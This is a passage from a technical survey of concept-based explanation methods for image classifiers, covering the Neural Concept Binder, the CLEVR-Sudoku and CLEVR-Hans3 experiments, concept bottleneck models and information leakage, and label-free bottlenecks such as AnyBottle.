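The switch-and-variant structure is not enough either. An existing VAE for sparse codes, which also mixes binary and continuous variables, did not produce useful strokes for the letter E. Each ingredient seems necessary, though the preference term depends most on the user knowing what a good answer looks like. For example, a rule that concepts should be small and only add or remove ink nearly describes a pen stroke. The evidence that the concepts are readable is the generated pictures themselves.

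### Continuous causal factors

Two years before the peer-reviewed version of the binary method appeared, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues showed that a causal objective could work without concept labels. They divide a continuous code into causal factors, α, and other factors, β. (This α is unrelated to the stroke variants above.) Training maximises the mutual information between α and the classifier's output, plus a weighted score for how closely the generated images match the data.

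For a classifier of the digits 3 and 8, they used one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor turned a 3 into an 8 without affecting its slant or thickness, while changing the others affected the slant and thickness but not the label. For the same three classes of clothing, they used two causal factors and four others. When they replaced one factor at a time with a random value, the classifier's accuracy fell significantly for the causal factors and hardly at all for the rest.

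Continuous factors can separate what affects the classifier's output from what does not, but it is less clear that they can separate the things that affect it from each other. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyse a case where this is difficult, in which a classifier gives a positive output only if a point is far enough along both of two directions. Moving along both together changes the output most, so the causal term favours aligning both factors with the same diagonal. Only the term for matching the data favours separating them, and the user has to give that term enough weight.

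Tran and colleagues found something similar with six letters. They trained the continuous model with ten factors, three of them causal, and examined the most influential one, which affected the bottom, middle and right strokes. Lowering it turned one D into a B and another D into a C, so no short description covers its effect. Raising it on an A or a B changed the shape of the right stroke as well as the middle stroke.

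The binary model does better here, and its "off" position has an obvious meaning that a continuous scale lacks. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which had no preference term suited to pen strokes. The evidence is also again a set of pictures. Tran and colleagues note that binary switches may not suit properties such as colour or length.

### Why photographs are harder

All three datasets contain small greyscale pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds, and the classifiers distinguish three, four or six classes. Tran and colleagues say the method can in principle work wherever one can train a generative model, but they expect readable concepts to be harder to find in more complicated domains. They leave medical images, text and tables to future work.

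The preferences would need replacing first. Turning a zebra's striped coat plain brown would lighten the black stripes, darken the white ones and change most of the animal, so both preferences would count against what is surely the right concept.

The causal term also takes much more computation as concepts are added, because it covers every combination of switches. There are 8 combinations for three concepts and 1,048,576 for twenty. Estimating the term from a sample of combinations would be an obvious remedy, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues already use samples for their continuous factors.

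O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assume that the classifier supplies gradients, meaning how each class probability changes with the pixels, even though they call it a black box. Training the binary switches with a similar objective would seem to need gradients too, and an online service that returns only labels or scores does not provide them.

### Later work

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to explain several classifiers of the same data with one set of discovered concepts. The concepts are continuous, and a mask of zeros and ones selects which of them each classifier needs. A small decision tree then predicts the classifier's output from the selected concepts. The tree is easy to read but only approximates the classifier, so the method generates extra training images to make the approximation closer. It also penalises statistical dependence between concepts, whereas the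 binary method does not assume that concepts are independent.

Other work has used only simple images. *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) reports experiments on D-sprites and Shapes3D, two datasets with known generating factors. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) examines how binary concepts depend on one another, but does not explain a classifier. From 10,000 rendered images of balls and a seesaw, each reduced to 16 × 16 black or white pixels, it recovered the correct causal graph among four binary variables.

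The causal approach has been adopted more widely than the binary concepts. *GLANCE* (2022) uses information flow to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) uses counterfactual images from a pretrained generative model to compute causal scores for any image classifier, which avoids training a new generator for each one. However, Tran and colleagues point out that in methods of this type, a separately trained generator may not keep the useful concepts apart.

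*OCCAM* (2026) describes the concepts in an image in open-ended natural language instead of a learned code. It removes them from the image one at a time, records how much the classifier's scores change, and combines the effects across many images. It needs only the scores, so it works with less access to the classifier than a method that requires gradients. Removing concepts can support an explanation such as "because it has A", but supporting "because it lacks C" would also require adding concepts.

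Two other systems from 2026 also use on/off concepts but do not discover them for an existing classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) lets users toggle concepts while a diffusion model generates the picture, but it builds the classifier into the generator. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) relies on experts to choose concepts and write logical rules that combine their presence and absence, such as one that identifies a bee partly by the green colour of its head and thorax. None of these methods trains on/off switches for their causal effect on an existing classifier of photographs, so it remains open whether doing so would yield concepts as clean as the strokes in the letter example.

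## Neural Concept Binder: discrete concepts from unlabelled images

The binary codes of Gat and colleagues and of Tran and colleagues each describe a whole picture, so when a picture contains two objects, the code may not show which properties belong to which object. If one bit means "red" and another means "cube", a code with both bits on fits a picture of a red cube and also a picture of a red sphere next to a blue cube. In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer and colleagues give each object its own code, with separate symbols for properties such as colour and shape.

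Neural Concept Binder learns its symbols from unlabelled images, before there is a classifier to explain. Stammer and colleagues then train a classifier that receives only these symbols, so intervening on a symbol shows exactly what the classifier would do. The meaning of a symbol is much less certain, and a large part of the method is designed to help a person work it out.

The images come from CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each object has one of eight colours, one of two sizes and one of two materials. In the CLEVR-Easy variant, all the objects are large and metallic.

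### One slot for each object

The first half of the system is SysBinder, from *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022). SysBinder builds on slot attention, a mechanism that *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced to find the objects in a scene.

An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small region. A slot is a further vector, which starts out random and should end up describing one object. In each round, the program scores how well every slot matches every region, then divides each region among the slots:

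share of region l that goes to slot n = exp(qₙ · kₗ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qₘ · kₗ / √D).

Here qₙ is a vector computed from slot n, kₗ is one computed from region l, D is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over all slots. If two slots score 2 and 0 for a region, they get 88% and 12% of it. The shares of a region always add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if the others' combined share shrinks. A small recurrent network then updates each slot using a weighted average of its regions. After several rounds, a slot typically covers one object.

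Training requires no outlines or names of objects. It only rewards the system for rebuilding the picture from the slots.

### One block for each property

A slot on its own mixes up everything about its object. Singh and colleagues therefore cut it into pieces of equal length, called blocks, and update each block with its own recurrent network. They also give each block a memory of learned vectors, or prototypes, and replace the block's value with a mixture of them:

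new block = Σₖ wₖ cₖ,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the block's prototypes, and the weights wₖ add up to 1 and are larger for prototypes that resemble the old value. The block can pass on only what such a mixture can express, which encourages it to specialise in one property.

When Singh and colleagues removed this memory, the system still separated the objects and its slots still contained the same information, but the blocks separated the properties much less well. Replacing the decoder with a simpler one had a similar effect. Separation was also poor with only four blocks for the three varying properties of CLEVR-Easy (colour, shape and position), and it improved with eight. The blocks therefore come to represent properties only with a suitable design, and even then nothing guarantees that a block will contain exactly one property.

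The clearest evidence that blocks specialise comes from swapping them. When Singh and colleagues swapped the colour blocks of two objects in a scene, the objects in the decoded image had exchanged colours but kept their shapes and positions.

### From blocks to symbols

SysBinder's blocks are continuous, because the mixture weights can take any value. The Neural Concept Binder makes them discrete after SysBinder is trained. It collects the blocks of many objects and clusters each block separately with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without being told how many there are. For each cluster, it stores the average, some typical members and the cluster's number. It then gives each block of a new object the cluster number of the nearest vector stored for that block.

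Take a purple cube in a CLEVR-Easy scene. One slot covers it, and SysBinder divides this slot into eight blocks. In a model that Stammer and colleagues show, block 2 represents shape and block 8 represents colour, with two clusters for purple, numbers 9 and 10. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a block has just two numbers, that the cube's colour block is (0.9, 0.2), and that the memory contains three vectors:

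| Stored vector | Symbol | Distance from (0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.1) | 9 (purple) | 0.14 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | 10 (purple) | 0.45 |
| (−0.8, 0.3) | 3 (another colour) | 1.70 |

The cube gets symbol 9 for colour. Its shape block gets the symbol of a cluster of cubes, and the other six blocks get symbols in the same way. The classifier receives only these eight symbols. A second purple object whose colour block is (0.8, 0.4) would get symbol 10, although a person would see the same colour. HDBSCAN has no information about which differences people care about, so it can easily split one category into two.

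### Four ways to inspect a symbol

The simplest way to inspect a cluster is to ask the system for its stored members, or for other images that get the same symbol, and look for what they have in common. In block 2 of the model above, this revealed three clusters with recognisable shapes and one ambiguous cluster.

A person can also ask why an object has one symbol and not another. The system shows examples of both so that the person can look for the difference. This helps when the examples of each symbol have several things in common, as with large blue spheres and large green spheres.

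To show what an object would look like with another symbol, the system replaces the object's block with a stored vector from that symbol's cluster and decodes the result. Stammer and colleagues found that replacing block 2 with a vector from another cluster changed the object's shape, while using a vector from the object's own cluster did not.

Finally, a user can ask which concepts are similar, as measured by the distance between their stored vectors. If two clusters are close together but look unrelated to a person, SysBinder has probably organised that block badly.

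The "what if" picture shows what a symbol means, but not what a classifier would do, because no classifier is used to make it. Finding that out requires changing the symbol in the code and running the classifier on the changed code. If the classifier relies only on colour, for example, the picture might show a cube turning into a sphere while the class stays the same. In the method of Tran and colleagues, by contrast, the classifier takes the generated picture as its input.

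The picture also contains more detail than the symbol. The decoder works from one particular stored vector, so two members of an ambiguous cluster can produce quite different pictures, even though the classifier gets the same symbol for both and must give the same output. Looking at several pictures before naming a symbol is therefore sensible.

### The gain and cost of discretising

To measure how much information the symbols preserve, Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees to predict an object's properties from its code. The table gives the average accuracy on CLEVR over three runs. The last column is for a cruder symbol, the index of the SysBinder prototype with the largest weight.

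| Codes used for training | Continuous blocks | Neural Concept Binder | Largest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.86% | 97.26% | 86.22% |
| 200 | 97.61% | 96.80% | 81.13% |
| 50 | 93.25% | 94.67% | 61.67% |
| 20 | 79.11% | 88.57% | 49.79% |

With 2,000 labelled codes, discretising lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, a small loss given that it reduces 2,048 numbers to at most 16 symbols. With 20, it raises accuracy by 9.5 points, and by 29 on CLEVR-Easy (94.22% against 64.88%). The clustering has already grouped similar objects without labels, so the tree only has to learn which symbols go with which property. With continuous blocks, it has to find useful thresholds among 2,048 numbers from 20 examples. Decision trees may be especially bad at this, and the comparison did not include other kinds of classifier.

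The codes in the last column are also discrete and do worst throughout, so discreteness alone does not explain the gain. They probably do worst because SysBinder learns its prototypes as ingredients of a mixture, not as categories. For example, if blue is 50% prototype A and 30% prototype B, and green is 50% A and 30% prototype C, then A is the largest prototype for both colours.

The choice of clustering algorithm also affects accuracy. With k-means, a simpler algorithm, accuracy was the same at 2,000 codes but only 73.52% at 20 codes, lower than with the continuous blocks.

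Stammer and colleagues also tried making SysBinder choose single prototypes from the start of training. Every run scored 36.46%, which is chance level (the average of 1/3 for shape, 1/8 for colour, and 1/2 each for size and material). Making the choices gradually more discrete during training worked better, scoring 88.90% with 2,000 codes, but the results varied a lot between runs. Clustering after training avoids having to send gradients through a discrete choice, for which Gat and colleagues needed the Gumbel-softmax trick.

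### Sudoku with pictures

Stammer and colleagues also built CLEVR-Sudoku, a set of Sudoku puzzles with pictures of solids in place of digits. Every "1" in a puzzle might be a yellow sphere, for example. The solver gets up to ten example pictures for each digit and trains a decision tree to convert symbols into digits. An ordinary Sudoku program then fills in the 30 empty cells. Misreading just one of the 51 given pictures can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the test is much stricter than average accuracy.

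The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The supervised encoder is a slot attention network that learned the properties from labels. The last two columns are for the discovered symbols after revision.

| Puzzles, examples per digit | Supervised encoder | Discovered symbols | Revised by GPT-4 | Revised by simulated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy, 1 | 35.22 | 6.13 | 34.61 | 54.41 |
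| CLEVR-Easy, 3 | 40.07 | 47.30 | 48.25 | 64.00 |
| CLEVR-Easy, 10 | 44.36 | 63.21 | 61.83 | 70.10 |
| CLEVR, 1 | 54.90 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 3.23 |
| CLEVR, 3 | 69.99 | 12.36 | 16.18 | 36.19 |
| CLEVR, 10 | 77.71 | 38.24 | 27.75 | 48.97 |

With ten examples, Stammer and colleagues report averages of about 50% for the discovered symbols and 61% for the supervised encoder across the two kinds of puzzle. But the discovered symbols are 19 points better on CLEVR-Easy and 39 points worse on CLEVR, where size and material also matter. The symbols therefore seem good enough for two properties but considerably less reliable for four.

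Even a small error rate spoils many puzzles. On CLEVR-Easy with ten examples, the tree misclassified 1.35% of the pictures. If the errors were independent, it would classify all 51 pictures correctly in only half of the puzzles. It actually did so in 63%, because the errors tend to occur in the same puzzles.

The cruder symbols, based on the largest prototype, solved no puzzles. Their error rate was about 88%, roughly what guessing among nine digits would give. This is odd, because the same kind of code gave 78.41% accuracy on the properties of CLEVR-Easy objects with 50 training codes, and ten examples for each of the nine digits make 90. The paper doesn't explain the drop, so I would give the zero score little weight.

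### Merging, deleting and adding concepts

A user can often fix a fault in the symbols without retraining anything, because the symbols depend on a list of stored vectors. The user can merge the two purples by changing every 10 to 9 in that block's list, or delete a concept by removing its vectors. An object that used to get the deleted symbol then usually gets the nearest remaining one, whether or not it fits. To add a concept, the user stores the blocks of some suitable objects under a new number.

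Adding can also impose categories on a continuous property, such as position in the scene, which clustering handles badly. Stammer and colleagues tried this on one model. They replaced the contents of a position block with examples of objects on the left and on the right, and a classifier could then easily tell the two apart.

The "human" in the Sudoku table is a program. It trains a decision tree to predict the true properties from the symbols, then deletes the symbols that are unimportant to the tree's predictions, without merging any. The improvement shows what deletion can achieve when guided by correct labels. It is still unknown how well people would do by looking at examples.

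GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, had to rely on the pictures. Stammer and colleagues asked it to list the properties of the example objects. They deleted a concept if its examples had no listed property in common, and merged two concepts if all the examples of both shared a property. The second rule is risky because it would merge a "cube" symbol and a "sphere" symbol if all their examples happened to be large. The revisions helped when there were few examples per digit, but with ten examples per digit they reduced the result on CLEVR from 38% to 28%. Stammer and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistent descriptions, which led to the loss of useful concepts. Newer models may well describe the objects more consistently, but this would not fix the merging rule.

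Revising the list cannot help if SysBinder has failed to separate the properties. Stammer and colleagues also report results that exclude one model, which they judged faulty after inspecting which of its concepts were similar. The averages and spreads with and without this model imply that the three revised CLEVR models solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the puzzles with ten examples, and that the excluded model was the one at 2%. On CLEVR-Easy, however, the excluded model had solved 69%, almost the same as the average, so this kind of inspection does not always identify the worst-performing model.

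### Large gray cubes

To see whether the symbols make a classifier's decisions understandable, Stammer and colleagues trained a neural network on them to sort pictures of single objects into three classes. The classes come from CLEVR-Hans3, which defines them by simple rules about the objects' properties. With no misleading patterns in the training data, the network reached over 95% accuracy, about the same as with supervised concepts.

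They then scored each symbol's contribution to the class with Integrated Gradients, kept the high-scoring symbols, and named them by inspection. In each symbol, the letter stands for the block and the number for the cluster.

| Rule for the class | Important symbols | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | C4 (gray), H5 (red or gray), K5 (large), O13 (gray), P6 (gray) | "A large gray object" |
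| Small metal cube | B4 (cube), D4, H1, I1, K1 (all small) | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | B1 (sphere), C7, H4 (both blue), O1 (small or blue), P2 (blue, green or purple) | "A blue sphere" |

Each interpretation omits part of the rule. The first leaves out the cube shape, the second the metal, and the third the size. The interpretations could still describe the network correctly. Neither of the other classes contains large gray objects, so the network can recognise the first class without checking for a cube. But the threshold could also explain the omission, if "cube" contributed slightly too little to appear on the list.

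The scores aren't enough to settle this, just as the hooves' share of the score in the toy zebra classifier didn't show whether removing them would change the label. The obvious test is a counterfactual query that gives the network the code of a large gray sphere and checks whether it still outputs the first class. Stammer and colleagues don't report this test, though it would take little effort because it requires only new symbols.

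The symbols also don't correspond one-to-one with object properties. Four of them cover gray, and one of these also covers red. P2 covers three colours. Block H mixes colour and size, with one symbol for red or gray, one for blue and one for small, so a small blue object can get only one of the two symbols that describe it.

This makes counterfactual queries harder to pose. Suppose we ask whether the network would still output the first class if the cube were red. Changing C4 alone produces a code with one symbol for red and two that still mean gray, a combination that no real object may ever have. Even if each of the 16 blocks had only two symbols, there would be 65,536 possible codes, while CLEVR's solids have 96 combinations of shape, colour, size and material. The network's output for a contradictory code is weak evidence of how it would classify a real red cube. It would be better to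 copy the full set of symbols from an actual large red cube, or to merge and clean up the symbols first.

These explanations come from one trained model, and another run might divide the properties more neatly. But the explanations show that concept alignment can be poor even when the symbols are discrete and easy to inspect. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) similarly notes that slots do not automatically match the objects and properties that a logical rule refers to.

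### Removing a shortcut

CLEVR-Hans3 also has a version with a deliberately misleading pattern in the training pictures, where all the large cubes of the first class are gray. In the test pictures, the large cubes of that class can have any colour. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced the CLEVR-Hans data to show that even classifiers built on concepts can be right for the wrong reason. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

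The network that Stammer and colleagues trained on the discovered symbols relied on the gray cubes. Its accuracy was 99.22% on new pictures with the same gray cubes but only 79.29% on the test pictures.

They tried two remedies. The first adds a penalty during training whenever the network's explanation relies on the symbols for gray. The second sets those symbols to zero, as if the system had not detected them, and retrains the network. Both raised test accuracy, the second by more. The second is also simpler, since the network can't rely on a symbol it never receives, whereas a penalty is traded off against the rest of the training objective.

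However, this works only if someone finds every symbol that carries the colour, because the network could have gone on using any of the four that was missed. Zeroing H5 would also remove some information about red. The experiment used a single model and began with the knowledge that gray was the problem. If the shortcut were unknown, a person would have to notice it in a list like the one in the table.

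### From rendered solids to photographs

All of these results come from rendered scenes with a few clearly separated solids, and Singh and colleagues left natural scenes to future work. A method for photographs would have to find the objects and divide each one into properties.

Slot attention has made progress on the first. *QASA* (2026) credits DINOSAUR (2023) with scaling it to real images by reconstructing a large pretrained network's features instead of pixels. But DINOSAUR's slots are not divided into blocks for properties such as colour and shape.

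The second problem is still hard even with rendered scenes. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) criticise SysBinder for cutting each slot into equal-sized blocks. They found that SysBinder's results depended more on the random starting point than their method's did, and that even its best run had trouble swapping the sizes of two objects in a harder version of CLEVR.

Their alternative first trains ordinary slots and then looks for properties within them, assuming that a slot is roughly the sum of one contribution from each property. If so, subtracting the slot of a red cube from that of an otherwise identical blue cube should give about the same "red to blue" vector as the same subtraction with two spheres. Gandhi and colleagues compared such pairs of vectors by cosine similarity. For slot attention on CLEVR-Easy, the similarity was 0.66 for two estimates of the same change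 and 0.22 for changes in different properties. On MOVi-C, a more complex set of rendered scenes, the figures for another slot method were 0.22 and 0.10, so the pattern was much weaker. They tested property discovery itself only on variants of CLEVR, and they don't turn the blocks into symbols.

Other work handles photographs by giving up the division into properties. *DCBM* (2024) clusters regions of photographs and uses the clusters as concepts. For bird photos, these include legs, but also a bird sitting vertically on a tree trunk, which combines an object, a pose and a background. Asking what the classifier would do without that concept would not show which part of it mattered.

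*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), from the same institutions as the Neural Concept Binder, also represents images by their objects but relies mostly on pretrained models. A detector finds objects in a photograph, a second model scores each cropped object and the whole image for a list of concepts, and a linear classifier classifies the image from the combined scores. The paper tests this method on several collections of photographs, including a new one, COCOLogic, whose classes, such as "Pair of Pets", depend on logical combinations of objects.

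How the system combines the scores affects which queries it can answer. If it sums them over all objects, a photo of a red car and a blue bus gets nearly the same total as one of a blue car and a red bus. The same problem arises when one code represents a whole picture. Keeping a separate list of scores for each object avoids this, but the classifier's input then grows with the number of objects.

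None of these systems discovers a separate symbol for each property of each object in unlabelled photographs, as the Neural Concept Binder does in unlabelled images of rendered solids. Results on photographs would also be harder to check. In CLEVR, the program that renders a scene records the true colour, shape, size and material of every solid, so one can count how often a symbol matches them. A photograph of a zebra has no such record, and it is unclear what the full list of its properties would be.

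## Concept bottleneck models: predicting through labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model learns from concepts that people have labelled, such as the properties of a photographed animal. It first predicts these concepts from the photo and then predicts the class from the concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier versions from 2009 for faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea so that people could ask questions such as whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur.

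### Training with concept labels

The model has two parts. A network g turns the photo x into one score per concept, and a smaller network f turns those scores into a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). To build one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and penalise the units for getting the concepts wrong. They compare three ways of training it:

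- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from photos, and teaches f to predict the class from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on the scores that g outputs.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising class error + λ × concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

The experiments used 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and 36,369 knee x-rays, labelled with ten clinical findings and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The standard network in the table was not trained on concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict each concept from the network's layers.

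| Training | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong | Error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy somewhat on birds but not on x-rays. Of the three training methods, joint training does best on birds, probably because it can adjust the concept scores to help predict the class.

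### Correcting one concept

Suppose a small bottleneck model separates two sparrows, the Savannah and the Le Conte's, with the invented formula

score = 4 × striped chest − 3 × warm-coloured eyebrow − 1,

and outputs Savannah when the score is above zero. In one photo of a Savannah sparrow, grass hides part of the chest. The model gives "striped chest" a probability of 0.1 and "warm-coloured eyebrow" 0.2, so the score is 0.4 − 0.6 − 1 = −1.2, and the output is Le Conte's. A birdwatcher who can see the stripes sets "striped chest" to 1. The score becomes 4 − 0.6 − 1 = 2.4, and the output changes to Savannah.

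The same operation answers counterfactual queries. Koh and colleagues stress that these answers describe the effect of changing a concept's value inside the model, not of changing the actual bird or patient. For instance, swelling may help a model predict arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

In practice, one can't simply set a concept's probability to 1 in the sequential and joint bird models, because f takes the raw score from which the probability is computed, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite raw score. Koh and colleagues instead set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its raw scores in the training data, and an absent one to the 5th. This rule can fail for rare concepts. If only 3% of the photos show a crest and the detector ranks them all highest, the 95th percentile is the score of a photo without one.

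Koh and colleagues tested corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of related concepts. The independent model gained the most, as expected, because its second part had learned from true concept values. A joint x-ray model with a small λ got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts.

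The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They used a majority vote to give all training photos of a species the same attributes, and assumed that the person correcting the model makes no mistakes. Each correction therefore comes from the species' attribute list, so it reveals information about the correct label as well as describing the bird.

### A wing colour score that encodes the species

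Suppose two equally common species both have brown wings. The label "brown wings" is then true for every photo, so it cannot help tell the species apart. But a jointly trained model might score this concept 0.7 for species A and 0.9 for species B. Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. If f predicts B whenever the score is above 0.8 and A otherwise, its species predictions are always correct too.

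This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the class as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, Y the class, and I the mutual information. Here, the true concept gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit, which is all there is to know. A score can also leak information about another concept.

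Species A and B both have brown wings. To estimate what the model would output for a photo of B if the wings were not brown, we can set the brown-wings score to 0.05. The predicted class changes to A, which suggests that the model recognises B by its brown wings, even though A shares them. The answer correctly describes the effect of changing the score, but not what wing colour contributes.

Corrections can fail in the same way. If a person looks at a photo of species A and confirms that its wings are brown, the program may raise the score for brown wings from 0.7 to 0.95. The predicted class then changes from A, the correct species, to B.

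Leakage also occurs without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts was "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Each score is a probability that depends on how far an image lies from a boundary, such as the one between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies between digits even when the answer is always "no".

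Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined the class by whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave the model labels for only two of the numbers. A network that received those two true on/off labels reached an AUC of 0.875 (a measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third number.

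### On/off concepts as a remedy

An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the class predictor. In the wing example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, so the predictor receives the same input for A and B. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the best this concept allows. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this effect on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the class. The model was highly accurate with unrounded scores, but its accuracy fell to near 50% when they were rounded.

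Rounding limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it. A single on/off concept can carry at most one bit, but eight have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species a different one. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless on/off concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect. A detector's mistakes can also leak information. For example, if it misses brown wings mainly in species A, an "off" for that concept is evidence for species A.

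Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest comparing soft and hard scores to find faults in the concept list. If a model predicts the class much better from soft scores, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refinement.

### A condition for a real bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the name "bottleneck" was wrong from the start, since the usual training would accept a representation that contained the whole photo, as long as it predicted the concept. For a real bottleneck, they propose the condition

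I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0,

where Zⱼ is the representation of concept j, X the photo and Cⱼ the true concept. In words, once one knows whether the concept is present, the photo gives no further information about its representation. The wing colour score violates this condition because, among brown-winged birds, it still depends on the species in the photo.

Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds a penalty to the joint training. For on/off concepts, training in effect minimises

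class error + β × concept error + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the raw score, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The raw scores behind 0.7 and 0.9 are about 0.85 and 2.20. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which removes the difference between the species, and the model adds random noise that blurs what remains. An intervention then sets the score to 3 or −3, so it no longer needs a percentile.

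Almudévar and colleagues tested the model with deliberately incomplete concept lists. They measured how much information the representation contains about the omitted properties beyond what the listed concepts provide, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about those properties. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with a minimal one at the strongest penalty.

| Data | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, minimal |
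|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (rendered objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the rendered objects, the penalty removed the measured leakage and accuracy collapsed, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy must have come almost entirely from information outside the concepts. The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed about a twentieth of the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues say complete removal remains difficult on such varied data.

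The measure can also miss leakage. On Shapes3D, where the class is the object's shape, it covers only the colours of the floor and wall. With the weakest penalty, the measured leakage is just 2.5%. Yet the model identifies every shape, while two models that predict the class from on/off concepts reach 29.7% accuracy. The representation must therefore still contain the shape.

Interventions became more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary bottleneck models, whereas it reduced the error of the minimal models. On AwA2, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded almost identically to interventions.

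### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles, however well it detects the other concepts. Leakage can supply the missing information, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if the model still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, training should also minimise the class error that remains when every concept is set to its true value.

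This is a reasonable position for someone who wants an accurate model that experts can correct, but it helps less with counterfactual explanations. Researchers usually test interventions by correcting concept scores and checking that accuracy rises. A counterfactual query instead makes a correct score incorrect, for example by marking stripes as absent in a photo of a zebra. If the other scores still contain leaked information about the zebra, even a model that responds well to corrections may continue to output "zebra" when its concept list describes a horse.

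Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that removing leakage does not make an incomplete list of concepts complete, so a model without leakage still cannot fully explain a class that depends on an unlabelled property. But it can give an answer that depends only on the listed concepts, as the person asking the question normally assumes.

### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Labelling 112 attributes is expensive, and for many tasks nobody knows in advance which attributes matter. BotCL, the method in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), needs only class labels. It learns a set of prototype vectors along with the classifier, compares them with the regions of an image, and scores each concept's presence from 0 to 1. The classifier receives only these scores. Additional loss terms, including one for image reconstruction, constrain the prototypes. A person still has to work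 out what each concept means, as with the clusters of the Neural Concept Binder.

Other systems take their concepts from language. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with several of these. Label-free CBM asks a language model for words that describe each class, filters the list, and uses CLIP to score how well each word fits an image. Res-CBM starts from a bank of words, learns extra vectors when the words explain a class poorly, and matches each vector to its nearest word. DN-CBM discovers features and then names them.

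This saves labelling but makes the system depend on CLIP to identify what an image shows. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that the approach requires concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that has learned them, which may not exist for a specialised field. The vocabularies can also run to thousands of concepts, too many for anyone to inspect.

AnyBottle, from a group whose first author also led the work on the Neural Concept Binder, tries to keep only the concepts a task needs. It starts from 8,192 unnamed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image patch using a few entries from a large dictionary. An ordinary classifier trained on the same image embeddings serves as a teacher. The program then repeats these steps:

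1. Find the images on which the current concepts do worst at reproducing the teacher's outputs.
2. Find the patches in them that matter to the teacher but not to the concept-based classifier.
3. Among the features active there, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.
4. Retrain the concept-based classifier.

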